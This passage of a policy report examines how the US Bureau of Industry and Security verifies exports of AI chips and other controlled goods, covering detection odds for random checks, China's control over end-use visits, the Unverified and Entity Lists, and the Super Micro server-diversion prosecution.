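The inspectors therefore have a 58 percent chance of seeing only clean sites and a 42 percent chance of finding at least one that has diverted chips. With 19 visits, the chance of finding at least one rises to 89 percent, and with 20 it is just over 90 percent. In general, if D of N sites have diverted chips and inspectors visit n sites at random, the probability of finding at least one diverting site is 1 − C(N−D, n)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a.

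| Random visits to 100 sites | 1 site has diverted chips | 3 sites have | 10 sites have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 42% |
| 20 | 20% | 49% | 90% |
| 50 | 50% | 88% | over 99% |

The chance of catching a violation depends mostly on how common violations are. If 100 of 1,000 sites are diverting chips, five visits have a 41 percent chance of finding at least one of them, even though they cover only half of 1 percent of the sites. If only 10 of the sites are diverting chips, the chance falls to 5 percent.

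The same reasoning applies to the China table. If BIS had chosen its 174 verifications in fiscal 2024 at random, and smugglers had diverted one export in a hundred, officers would have had about an 83 percent chance of coming across at least one case. If smugglers had diverted one in a thousand, the chance would have been about 16 percent. BIS could use random checks at this scale to learn whether diversion was routine, but they would be a poor way to find a single large shipment of AI chips. A single hidden cluster might be all a government needs to break an AI agreement.

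The calculation also assumes that an inspector who visits the right site will notice the problem, even if the company has had time to prepare. If officers recognised diversion only half the time, the chance of detecting it in five visits would fall from 42 percent to about 23 percent. Even if they always recognised it, at five visits a year they would need four years to reach a 90 percent chance of detection, by which time a developer could have trained several generations of models.

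Good targeting can help more than extra visits. Suppose specialists use shipping records and tips to mark 20 of the 100 sites as suspicious, and eight of the 10 diverting sites are among them. Five random visits within the suspicious group have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one diverting site. If the group contained only five of the diverting sites, the chance would still be 81 percent.

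This advantage is the best argument for BIS's approach, but it depends entirely on the quality of the suspicions, so the auditors' complaint that the specialists choose shipments by personal habit should be taken seriously. If smugglers learned what BIS looks for and kept all 10 diverting sites out of the suspicious group, the five targeted visits would find nothing, however often BIS repeated them. An inspectorate that expects smugglers to adapt in this way should therefore keep some of its visits random.

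### Why one check in five is not a violation rate

Almost 20 percent of the Russia and Belarus checks did not result in a favorable rating. Specialists chose those checks from shipments that looked suspicious, so the figure is not the share of all American exports that are diverted. If one in five exports to China and Hong Kong had been doubtful in fiscal 2024, there would have been more than 350,000 doubtful exports that year, most of them presumably ordinary goods of little interest to smugglers.

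A high rate of unfavorable results doesn't prove that the program catches much either. An agency that made ten visits a year, all to its ten worst suspects, might get a bad result every time and still miss nearly every other violation. The State Department runs a separate program, Blue Lantern, for weapons and other defense exports. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems* reports that more than a third of the Blue Lantern cases closed in fiscal 2024 were unfavorable. The State Department may choose its targets better, or weapons buyers may behave worse, and the rates alone don't show which explanation is right.

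The change from one year to the next is better evidence. BIS made 174 Russia and Belarus checks in fiscal 2022 and 502 in fiscal 2023. If its specialists had found most of the bad cases in the first year, the extra visits should have turned up fewer. Instead, the share of unfavorable and unverified results rose slightly, from 18 to 20 percent, and unfavorable results alone rose from two to 36. Smuggling may have grown, and the specialists may have become better at spotting it. Still, it looks as though BIS had many worthwhile visits left to make, which is a good reason to pay for more officers.

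To learn how common violations are, BIS would have to check some exports it had no reason to suspect. A hundred random checks within a defined group, such as all shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asia, would use about 5 percent of a year's visits. If officers completed all of them and found no violations, BIS could be 95 percent confident that the violation rate in that group was below about 3 percent, provided that its officers can recognize diversion. The checks would also be a first step toward the measure of effectiveness that the auditors found BIS lacked.

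## Who decides whether a check in China takes place?

BIS can learn from random checks only if its officers can reach the sampled sites. In mainland China, they need the agreement of the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) under an April 2004 arrangement between the US and Chinese governments. MOFCOM has sometimes allowed visits on schedule, but BIS officials say it has at other times blocked them for years.

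### Two permissions

A BIS special agent can make arrests, execute warrants and seize goods inside the United States but not abroad, because international law does not let one state use police powers on another's territory without that state's consent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* (2004) that agents cannot even conduct investigations during post-shipment verifications.

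An officer can carry out a check only if the company lets them in and the host government doesn't object. Some governments don't ask BIS to tell them about a visit, so the officer can arrange it with the company alone. In other countries, a company that wants to cooperate still has to wait for its government to allow the visit.

BIS has some influence over the company because it can attach conditions to the license. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008), a study of chipmaking equipment and materials sold to China, counted 1,466 licenses that BIS approved for these goods from fiscal 2002 through 2007. Of these, 903 (about 62 percent) required a post-shipment verification. But a condition on an American license does not oblige MOFCOM to let anyone in. GAO did not report how many of the 903 checks took place because the Commerce Department would not let it publish the number, arguing that the figures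 would help smugglers work out where BIS looks. GAO reported only that checks on this equipment remained limited.

### Access before 2004

China received 2,644 dual-use licenses in fiscal 2000 to 2002, more than any other "country of concern" in GAO's 2004 study. Commerce officials told GAO that China made them follow set protocols for each check and limited the number of checks each year. In October 2003 Juster, then the head of BIS, said the bureau needed to be able to make routine checks in China to base licensing decisions on who the buyer was (FreightWaves, *U.S. wants more assurance of export compliance from China*, 2003).

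Checks were much easier in Russia, where the government did not ask for notice or restrict which goods officers could look at. GAO found that Commerce staff had always got in, although some government bodies wanted to clear the visit in advance. India refused access to some sites until 2003, but in May of that year it let agents into every facility they asked to see.

Russia once admitted officers easily without a treaty, but nothing comparable to a treaty kept the arrangement going after relations collapsed over Ukraine. BIS sent an officer to Moscow in 2004 but had none there by mid-2025. In the year after October 2022, BIS also moved every Russian company on its Unverified List to the stricter Entity List.

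GAO also found problems unrelated to access. Its staff visited or spoke to 25 companies in China, Hong Kong, India and Russia that had been checked, and nine of them said the American officials had not asked about the license conditions or tried to verify them. Only five had a copy of the conditions. GAO reviewed the records of 428 checks in countries of concern, and in 62 of them agents had given a favorable rating without seeing the goods.

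Many agents also lacked the technical background for the job. GAO surveyed the 35 agents who had taken part in checks, and 26 replied. More than three-quarters of those 26 said they had no training in electronics, telecommunications and several other fields. Those fields accounted for 89 percent of the checks in countries of concern.

BIS could fix most of this without asking the Chinese government. In February 2003, engineers from the Commerce and Defense Departments spent a day learning about a set of chipmaking tools, then went to China, examined the tools and concluded that the company was complying with its license. The Commerce Department generally accepted GAO's recommendations on training and license conditions, but rejected its conclusion that the checks gave only limited assurance, saying GAO had overstated the checks' role. BIS made a similar argument to the auditors in 2026.

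### The 2004 arrangement

The Commerce Department announced an End-Use Visit Understanding with China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) on April 21, 2004, during trade talks in Washington. The understanding covers controlled dual-use goods from the United States. The official summary, *The U.S.-China JCCT* (2004), describes procedures for end-use visits and for consultation between the two sides on other problems. A later rule proposal from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2006), adds that a Chinese vice minister and the head of BIS made the arrangement by exchanging letters, and that it applies to both pre-license checks and post-shipment verifications.

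The full terms are not public. The Commerce Department told GAO in 2008 that the details of the inspection mechanism were classified and that the understanding was the framework for all export control inspections in China. The 2004 announcement sets no deadline for MOFCOM to answer a request and does not specify who may accompany the officer. It is also unclear whether MOFCOM promised to accept any particular visit or only to follow a procedure for the visits it accepts.

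For many licensed sales, the exporter must first obtain an End-User Statement, in which China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) vouches for the buyer and the intended use. In 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring one for every licensed item worth more than $5,000, because it expected the statements to make checks easier to arrange. The final rule, *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007), raised the threshold to $50,000 for most exports. The same figure appears in BIS's guide for exporters, *China Export Control Information*.

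The visits depend partly on these statements. When BIS wanted to visit companies that had received goods without them, it had to ask the companies to obtain statements voluntarily, and GAO warned that BIS might not be able to review companies that declined. Most US exports to China need no license, so the requirement doesn't cover them. In 2005, BIS counted about $41 billion of exports to China, of which about $2.4 billion were under license.

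A rack of AI servers sold to a Chinese company under license would normally come with an end-user statement from MOFCOM, which BIS could cite when requesting a visit. Servers smuggled in through Malaysia would have no statement, because nobody told MOFCOM about them. BIS would have to ask MOFCOM to help it find goods that do not appear in Chinese paperwork.

In December 2023 Representative McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a review of BIS. According to Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*, a law firm's summary, the review found that the US agreement with China on end-use checks permits only one full-time export control officer in China, and that every check there requires Chinese consent. McCaul wanted the Commerce Department to renegotiate the agreement or restrict exports to China further.

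In the year after October 2022, BIS completed about as many checks in China as one officer typically completes in a year. Even if MOFCOM granted every request, visits to the mainland might not increase much unless it also admitted more American staff. The extra officers BIS wants Congress to fund would be more useful elsewhere.

At first the arrangement worked well. *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004), a US government news report, quotes Juster as saying in October 2004 that teams were making their visits on schedule without "any resistance" and had so far found no diversion. He said BIS could be more flexible about licenses for countries that let its officers in and less flexible for those that did not. India had received easier licensing for its space program and some power plants after agreeing to guard against diversion.

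China had a reason to accept such a bargain in 2004, when allowing more visits could get it more American technology. It has a weaker incentive for goods that BIS would refuse to license anyway, which at times have included the best AI chips.

### A dispute over trusted buyers

In June 2007 BIS created the Validated End-User program, which let selected companies in China receive certain controlled goods without a license for each shipment. In return, the companies had to keep records, use the goods only for civilian purposes and agree in advance to on-site reviews by American officials. BIS approved the first five companies in October 2007, two of which were subsidiaries of American firms.

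The companies had consented in writing, but BIS had not agreed with MOFCOM on how the reviews would work. In the same month, MOFCOM announced that Chinese entities could not host a foreign government for interviews or investigations about export controls without its permission. It also asked BIS not to approve more companies until the two sides had agreed on terms. If the notice applies to every company established in China, the Chinese subsidiary of an American firm would need Beijing's permission to let a US official inspect its machines.

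A senior MOFCOM official told GAO in March 2008 that the reviews should take place under either the 2004 understanding or a new agreement written for the program. BIS asked for one review under the 2004 terms. The Commerce Department said Chinese officials were receptive, but the two sides then agreed to postpone the visit while they negotiated.

GAO recommended that BIS suspend the program until it had an agreement with China and its own procedures for the reviews. BIS's officer in Beijing had told GAO that she did not know of any such procedures. The Commerce Department refused, saying that the 2004 understanding already allowed inspections and that talks on an addendum were nearly complete. MOFCOM agreed to site visits in early 2009, after the program had nearly collapsed, according to the US-China Business Council's *The Struggles of Shipping Dual-Use Goods to China*.

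MOFCOM wanted written terms before foreign officials entered companies on its territory, and BIS had launched the program without them, so MOFCOM was not simply being obstructive. Even so, the episode shows the limits of a company's promise. BIS had chosen firms with long records of compliance and strong commercial reasons to cooperate, but it could not visit them until MOFCOM agreed.

### More than two years without a check

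In February 2022 BIS added 33 parties in China to the Unverified List. Its stated reason, as reported by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, was that it could not complete end-use checks satisfactorily for reasons outside the US government's control. Those reasons could include a company being unable to produce the goods, a ministry refusing a visit or a city being in lockdown.

BIS officials later blamed the Chinese government for the halt in end-use checks. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* reported that Kurland, a senior BIS enforcement official, repeated Axelrod's account of the halt in testimony in January 2024. A halt of more than two years must have begun by October 2020, when China was imposing some of the world's strictest pandemic controls, so the pandemic may explain some of it.

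*Tech war*, a November 2022 newspaper report by Pan, cites a source who said that visits by American officials were often denied or postponed, with Covid-19 controls or conflicting schedules given as the reasons. *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls on China*, a summary by the law firm Hughes Hubbard, mentions reports that the Chinese government persistently refused to schedule checks on time. These accounts are consistent with a mixture of outright refusals, postponements and real health restrictions, but nobody has published a count of each.

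China kept most of its pandemic controls until December 2022. But Pan reported in November that BIS staff at the Beijing embassy had suddenly become busy, and that one of them was due to visit Wuhan that week. The Chinese health rules had barely changed by then, but the United States had changed its policy in October. If officers could travel to Wuhan while the controls were still in force, the controls cannot have been the only obstacle to checks in the months before.

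This argument is weaker for 2020 and early 2021, when travel inside China was sometimes very difficult and officials everywhere were canceling visits. The pandemic may well explain how the halt began, but the timing of its end looks much more like a decision by MOFCOM.

Estevez, who then headed BIS, said in December 2022 that MOFCOM had become more forthcoming, but that BIS had seen such changes of attitude before and would have to see how long this one lasted. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* reported his remarks, and also that former BIS officials said MOFCOM had obstructed checks in the past. China's limits on visits before 2004 and the postponed review of 2008 both came long before Covid-19.

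If MOFCOM postpones a visit indefinitely, the BIS officer never sees the goods, which is also the result of a refusal. But postponing lets China say truthfully that it has not refused. A published deadline would make that claim harder to defend, because BIS could point to the day on which a postponement became a refusal.

### China's objections and its laws

MOFCOM has not rejected end-use visits in principle. Its officials negotiated the 2004 understanding, and in 2008 they offered two ways for the new reviews to go ahead. They have consistently maintained that the visits take place by agreement between the two governments, and that American law alone cannot give an American officer the right to enter a Chinese company.

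Beijing objects more strongly to the export controls themselves. It called the chip restrictions of October 2022 "bullying", and in February 2023 its Foreign Ministry published an attack on "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of US law against foreigners for what they do outside the United States. The EAR are an obvious example. From this point of view, a company that admits a BIS officer is helping a foreign government enforce illegitimate rules that exist partly to hold back Chinese industry.

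The objection has some force, because the published terms of the 2004 understanding cover American goods in China and include nothing about Chinese officers visiting companies in the United States. Congress would be unlikely to welcome such visits. But China took the goods knowing that they came with conditions, and it wanted more of them. The seller of a sensitive machine can reasonably ask to see it, and a buyer who finds the request offensive can buy from someone else, though few other companies sell leading AI chips.

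The 2007 notice, which GAO describes as a decree, is the Chinese measure that deals most directly with end-use checks. It lets MOFCOM decide on each visit. More recent laws are broader. The Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, bars people and organizations in China from providing export control information abroad if this could harm national security. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to get official approval before giving data stored in China to a foreign law enforcement agency.

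In its reply to the June 2026 audit, BIS told the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General that it is a law enforcement agency. The Data Security Law could therefore plausibly cover the invoices, customer lists and server logs that an officer might ask for. There appears to be no public case in which Chinese authorities used either law to stop a check or punish a company for hosting one. MOFCOM hardly needs these laws to stop a check, because it can withhold permission.

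The laws could matter more once MOFCOM has agreed to a visit. A data center might show an officer its racks but decline to say who rents them, arguing that the permission did not cover customer records. It is unclear whether MOFCOM's consent to a visit also counts as approval to hand over data.

### Access in 2025 and 2026

Little public evidence shows how MOFCOM has answered BIS's requests since 2024. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's figures combine China with Hong Kong and end in September 2024. Approvals fell in the last year they cover, possibly because MOFCOM had become less cooperative, BIS had cleared a backlog from the halt, or specialists were busy with Russia.

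BIS still had an officer in Beijing in mid-2025, so the arrangement had not broken down completely. The officer's presence is weak evidence of access, though, because MOFCOM may not have been granting visits. The worldwide rise in checks in fiscal 2025 is also inconclusive, since it could have come from more visits in other countries.

Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* describes a law that requires BIS to report to congressional committees every year on end-use checks and certain license applications. The reports would be most useful if BIS separately listed the visits that MOFCOM refused, those it postponed and those BIS never requested, because diplomats would handle the first two problems and BIS's supervisors the third.

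## Does the Unverified List make governments admit officers?

BIS cannot penalize MOFCOM for postponing a visit, but it can make American goods harder to get for the company it could not visit, usually by putting that company on the Unverified List. In October 2022 BIS threatened to move listed companies to the Entity List if their government kept blocking checks. China let officers in again within weeks. Russia did not, and BIS moved the listed Russian companies to the Entity List.

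### What a listing does to a company

The Unverified List is a supplement to the EAR. Its rules date from December 2013 and appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*. BIS may list a foreign company that has taken part in a sale covered by the EAR if BIS could not complete an end-use check for reasons outside the US government's control, such as obstruction by the host government.

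Once a company is on the Unverified List, suppliers can no longer use license exceptions to send it goods, so a sale that relied on one now needs a license. If the goods need no license, the supplier must first get a signed statement from the company giving its physical address (a post office box is not enough) and declaring who will use the goods and for what. In the statement, the company also agrees not to pass the goods to anyone the EAR bar from receiving them, and to cooperate with end-use checks on any transaction of the past five years that involved goods under the EAR. One statement can cover repeat shipments of the same items if the supplier keeps a log. Exporters must also file an electronic declaration for every shipment of physical goods to the company, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) noted when it revised the list that October.

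A listed company can keep buying most American goods because most need no license. The listing adds delays and paperwork, which may lead some suppliers to stop selling to it.

A Chinese company can sign the promise to cooperate but may be unable to keep it, because China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) decides whether the visit takes place. Companies in the Validated End-User program had the same problem in 2007.

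The Entity List is much harsher, and a company that lands on it will find it harder to get off.

| | Unverified List | Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | BIS could not confirm that the company is legitimate | The company acts against US security or foreign policy interests, or is at significant risk of doing so |
| Effect | No license exceptions, a signed statement, electronic declarations | A license for the goods named in the company's entry, which may be everything under the EAR |
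| Who adds a company | BIS | A committee of several departments, by majority vote |
| Who removes a company | BIS | The same committee, by unanimous vote |

The Commerce Department chairs the End-User Review Committee. The State, Defense and Energy Departments also have seats, as does the Treasury in some cases. Any one member can keep a company on the Entity List.

### How a company gets off the Unverified List

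BIS usually removes a company from the Unverified List once it has completed a pre-license check or post-shipment verification and is satisfied that the company is genuine and reliable. If the host government is blocking the check, BIS may accept other proof, but the rules do not describe what would be enough.

A company on the Unverified List has to ask for removal in writing and send evidence. The deputy assistant secretary for export enforcement at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes the final decision. Few companies seem to ask. In *Entity List and Unverified List Requests* (2026), a notice about the paperwork, BIS expected about 20 requests across the two lists to change or remove an entry, at 15 hours' work each. By comparison, BIS told its auditors that it had put more than 815 parties on the Entity List over Russia's war in Ukraine alone.

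Removal from the Unverified List also doesn't protect a company from the Entity List. BIS can verify a company and add it to the Entity List on the same day, as it did with one Chinese manufacturer in December 2022.

### The policy of October 7, 2022

Until October 2022, companies whose government blocked a check risked being put on the Unverified List and little else. BIS then amended the EAR to make a host government's "sustained lack of cooperation" with checks a ground for putting a company on the Entity List. On the same day, Axelrod, then assistant secretary for export enforcement, set a timetable in a memorandum. The law firm Akin Gump describes how the timetable works in *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

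Suppose BIS asks on March 1 to visit a company in Shenzhen, and MOFCOM does not schedule the visit. On April 30, after 60 days, BIS starts the process of putting the company on the Unverified List. If BIS lists the company that day and MOFCOM still does nothing by the end of a second 60-day period, on June 29, BIS asks the End-User Review Committee to add the company to the Entity List. BIS promises only to start this process, because the committee still has to vote. For companies already on the Unverified List on October 7, 2022, the second period began that day and ended on December 6.

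A company that has done nothing wrong, and has urged its ministry to let the officer in, could still lose its American suppliers a little over four months after the request. BIS argues that it has to judge risk, and that diversion is more likely when it cannot see what a company has done with the goods, whoever is to blame. This is a reasonable ground for refusing to sell, and the Unverified List already allowed for it. But the harsher penalty also uses companies to put pressure on their governments, even though some companies have no influence over their government and can only wait.

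BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy. They included ShanghaiTech University, Yangtze Memory Technologies, which is a large maker of memory chips, and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Akin Gump noted that BIS did not disclose which listings resulted from government obstruction. Outsiders, and perhaps some of the listed parties, therefore could not tell which parties the 60 days applied to.

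### Yangtze Memory Technologies

BIS added Yangtze Memory to the Unverified List on October 7, 2022. From then on, American suppliers could not use license exceptions to ship to the company, and they needed its signed statement before shipping parts that required no license. Goods already on their way before November 7 could proceed on the old terms. If BIS had listed the company because MOFCOM was blocking a check, MOFCOM had until December 6 to arrange one.

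On December 15 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was adding Yangtze Memory to the Entity List. The bureau's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) gave the grounds as "reasons not related to the prevention of an end-use check", although the dates fit the policy closely. According to Alper's *Biden blacklists China's YMTC, crackdowns on AI chip sector* (2022), US officials feared that the company could divert American technology to Huawei and Hikvision, two Chinese companies already on the Entity List.

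BIS has not said publicly whether an officer visited Yangtze Memory. On December 6, the day the 60 days ran out, Estevez declined to tell a Washington audience whether BIS had checked any particular company, Export Compliance Daily reported. Yangtze Memory was not among the Chinese parties that BIS declared verified ten days later. The check may never have taken place, or it may have had a poor result. Either way, the committee did not need the new ground because it had a separate reason to act.

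BIS verified Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which makes chipmaking machines, and took it off the Unverified List. A second rule that took effect the same day put the company on the Entity List, again for reasons unrelated to blocked checks (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022). This left the company worse off than before, even though MOFCOM had cooperated with BIS over it.

The two cases suggest that the policy gives little incentive to a company that Washington already distrusts, because such a company may end up on the Entity List whether or not its government admits officers. The incentive is stronger for the ordinary manufacturers and laboratories that made up most of the Unverified List, because a successful check did solve their problem.

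### Checks in China after the policy

BIS removed 26 Chinese parties from the Unverified List on December 16, 2022, because it had verified them, according to the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022). One of the 26 was Shanghai Micro. In August 2023 BIS removed another 27 Chinese parties after successful checks. BIS's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023), which announced those removals, says its Unverified List policy led directly to checks being scheduled in China. By October 2023 BIS had completed more than 130 checks there in a year.

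BIS was praising its own policy, but the dates support its claim. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Restricted to 33 Chinese Entities Now on Unverified List* describes the large batch of listings in February 2022, before BIS backed such listings with the threat of the Entity List. Seven of those parties were off the list by October 7, eight months later. After BIS added the threat, 26 Chinese parties came off in ten weeks. If the Unverified List alone had been enough to persuade MOFCOM, the February listings should have had more effect.

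BIS announced the policy on the same day as its broad restrictions on chip exports to China, which Beijing condemned. The restrictions gave China a reason to stop cooperating on checks, but it began to cooperate more, so the policy's threat is a more likely cause than a general thaw in relations. The easing of pandemic controls may have helped later, but it came after the first new visits.

The 53 Chinese removals in December and August account for well under half of the 130 or more checks. The rest must have been on unlisted companies or on listed companies that did not pass. MOFCOM was apparently willing to do more than help listed companies get removed.

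### Were there really no checks before?

BIS officials testified that China had not allowed a single check for more than two years before the policy. But on the day BIS announced the policy, it removed nine Chinese parties from the Unverified List because it had been able to verify them. Seven of the nine had been listed only since February.

BIS may have accepted other proof in those cases, as the rules allow when a government blocks a check. MOFCOM may also have allowed a few visits shortly before the policy. In its August 2023 announcement, BIS described the earlier problem more mildly, as "lengthy scheduling delays". Access before October 2022 was very poor but may not have been zero.

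The audit figures are consistent with the testimony. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General counted 62 post-shipment verifications in fiscal 2022, 238 in fiscal 2023 and 174 in fiscal 2024. These counts cover only approved visits and exclude pre-license checks. They also include Hong Kong, where MOFCOM's arrangement with BIS was not the obstacle.

The EAR treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the officials' "over 130" checks in China may include some in Hong Kong. They probably meant the mainland, since 146 approvals over two years would be very hard to explain if Hong Kong had also been closed.

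Fiscal 2023 began six days before the policy, so it nearly matches the year the officials described. If all 62 approvals in fiscal 2022 were for Hong Kong, and Hong Kong had the same number in fiscal 2023, then the other 176 of that year's 238 approvals were for the mainland. BIS would have completed most but not all of these, which fits the 130 or more checks it reported. The Hong Kong figure is a guess, because neither BIS nor the auditors have published the split.

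Approvals fell by about a quarter in fiscal 2024 but were still nearly three times the fiscal 2022 figure and twice the figure for 2020 or 2021. The improvement lasted at least two years, even though Estevez had warned in December 2022 that MOFCOM had changed its attitude before.

### Russia, and the cases BIS did not pursue

On December 16, 2022, BIS moved nine Russian companies to the Entity List, the first it had moved there because of blocked checks. They included a port authority branch, a business security academy and several electronics firms. Selling them anything subject to the EAR now required a license, which BIS would normally refuse. Over the next year BIS moved every other Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List. There is no sign that the Russian government admitted an officer in response.

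BIS carried out its threat to put the Russian firms on the Entity List, but this did not get officers admitted, so weak enforcement does not explain the failure. By then the United States had cut off so much trade with Russia that the listings added little, and Moscow was fighting a war and had bigger concerns than a few firms' access to American parts. The listings may still have made those firms harder to supply through other countries.

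BIS never publicly applied the second stage to China. On December 16, it moved none of the Chinese parties on the list to the Entity List for blocked checks. A comparison of names in the October and December rules shows that 11 of the 31 parties listed in October had come off by then, Yangtze Memory had moved to the Entity List, and the other 19 remained on the Unverified List. MOFCOM may have scheduled their checks, which would have stopped the countdown, or BIS may have listed some of them for other reasons. BIS may also have been in no hurry to punish companies while China was becoming more helpful.

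BIS has been less consistent about the first stage. In the Russia and Belarus audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that only eight of 94 unverified checks had led to an Unverified List entry. These cases do not prove that BIS ignored its timetable, which applies only where a government is at fault. In many of them, officers may have been unable to find the company. But companies that see others fail a check and stay off the list have less reason to worry about failing one themselves.

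### Who has something to lose

BIS's threat to put a company on the Unverified List works only if the company takes it seriously and asks its government to admit the officer, and the government decides that the company's trade is worth the visit.

Suppose a company buys $20 million of American goods a year, and being put on the Entity List would end those purchases. If the company sees a 50 percent chance that a blocked check will get it listed, its expected loss is $10 million of purchases a year, which gives it a strong reason to lobby its ministry to allow the check. If it sees a 5 percent chance, the expected loss is $1 million. If the company is already on the Entity List and buys almost nothing from America, the expected loss is close to zero, however determined BIS is.

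On the day it listed Yangtze Memory, BIS also added 21 Chinese companies that develop, make or sell AI chips to the Entity List and restricted their access to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. BIS had good reasons to cut them off, since it believed they were close to bodies supporting China's military and defense industry. But it can no longer use the threat of the Entity List to get an officer into their offices. As the United States blacklists more of the Chinese AI industry, fewer companies have a reason to ask MOFCOM for a visit.

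A smuggler has little to lose from a listing either. If a front company in Malaysia buys AI servers and sends them on to China, the real user's name is not on the paperwork. If BIS lists the front company, the people behind it can set up another one.

The Entity List does not always cut a company off completely. BIS told Congress that the previous administration had granted more than 2,100 licenses for companies on the list, most of them for Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC. From April to December 2025, BIS granted 16 new ones, so the yearly rate fell from more than 500 to about 21. The threat of listing was therefore more serious for a company in 2025 than in 2022, provided the company still believed that BIS would list it.

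### Listings and trade truces in 2025 and 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept adding Chinese companies to the Unverified List after 2022, but in smaller numbers. A July 2024 rule added eight Chinese parties and removed six after verification (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Exports Restricted to 13 Entities Added to Unverified List*). BIS added three more in October 2024 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

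The next change, in April 2025, added 18 parties and removed five. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Adds and Removes Persons from the Unverified List* (2025) counts five Chinese parties among the additions and three among the removals. Six of the additions were in Finland, where BIS had an officer and presumably had no trouble with the government. It is more likely that BIS could not find the companies or that they could not account for their goods. BIS's report to Congress for fiscal 2025 lists no other change to the Unverified List between January 20 and September 30, and the April rule appears to be the latest.

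BIS seems to have largely stopped updating the list. The lack of recent changes could also mean that MOFCOM is arranging checks on time and BIS has no one to add, but when checks in China went well in 2022 and 2023, BIS announced dozens of removals, and it has announced none since April 2025. The lack of changes is weak evidence about access.

The trade talks are hard to blame for this directly, because the April rule came months before BIS made its main concession to Beijing that autumn. But they clearly affected the Entity List. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review, counts 143 additions in 2025 (82 in March, 32 in September and 29 in October) and none in the first half of 2026. In September 2025 BIS also extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties. Within two months it suspended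 that rule until November 10, 2026, because of negotiations with China.

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that an interagency committee approved Entity List entries in 2025 for the AI developer DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. By June 2026 the administration had not published them, because it did not want to raise tensions with Beijing. The Reuters report does not connect these companies with blocked checks. But adding a company to the Entity List because its government refused a visit would require the same kind of interagency approval, and MOFCOM now has reason to expect that no listing would follow.

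## What does a successful check prove about AI chips?

When BIS rates a check "favorable", an officer has seen certain equipment at one address on one day and found nothing wrong. That may be enough for most goods, but with AI chips, the equipment may not be what it appears, it may be moved the next week, and a company in another country may be using it over a network.

In a data center, the officer can compare a sample of serial numbers with BIS's records. Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records are poorly suited to the task. BIS holds license applications and export filings, which cover everything a company has received over the years, and the EAR doesn't require most companies to log what they have on site. Data centers with Validated End-User status must keep such logs and report twice a year. At other companies, if an officer counts 3,000 chips but the company has bought 5,000,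 the other 2,000 may be at a second site, in repair or lawfully resold.

Sometimes an officer can tell from the building alone that something is wrong, without a list of serial numbers. For example, a company might claim to run thousands of AI servers from a small office.

### Is the equipment genuine?

Super Micro, a California company, builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged its co-founder, a sales manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor over servers bound for China. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that large numbers of them went on to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly left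 within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

Super Micro's compliance staff audited the buyer in August 2025. Prosecutors say the conspirators showed the auditors non-working replicas after the real servers had gone to China, and later prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, dates that preparation to December 2025 and adds that, according to the indictment, the contractor made false statements to the Commerce officer.

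Prosecutors called this an attempt to pass the inspection and did not say in their announcement whether it fooled the officer. The charges followed about three months later, so investigators may already have had doubts. Even a visit that fails to expose a fake can help a prosecutor, because a suspect who stages one has to lie to a federal officer.

The contractor pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice. The court will sentence him in September 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The co-founder pleaded not guilty on April 1 (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*). His trial has moved to March 2027 because a grand jury subpoena to the company might produce documents useful to his defense (Rubenfeld,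 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). The sales manager has not appeared in court.

Super Micro is not a defendant, as the company stressed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). In August it said its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme. It also said it had dismissed some employees after an internal investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

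Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should confirm the identity of the people who meet them, look for signs of tampering and make sure the equipment works. If a chip is switched on, inspectors can also test whether it is genuine. Each modern AI chip contains a unique cryptographic key, which it can use to respond to a challenge in a way that no other chip can. Engineers call this attestation. A replica would fail because it has no key. Attestation takes longer than reading a label, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number and using attestation for confirmation. If most of the servers in a warehouse were replicas, testing a handful at random would almost certainly expose them.

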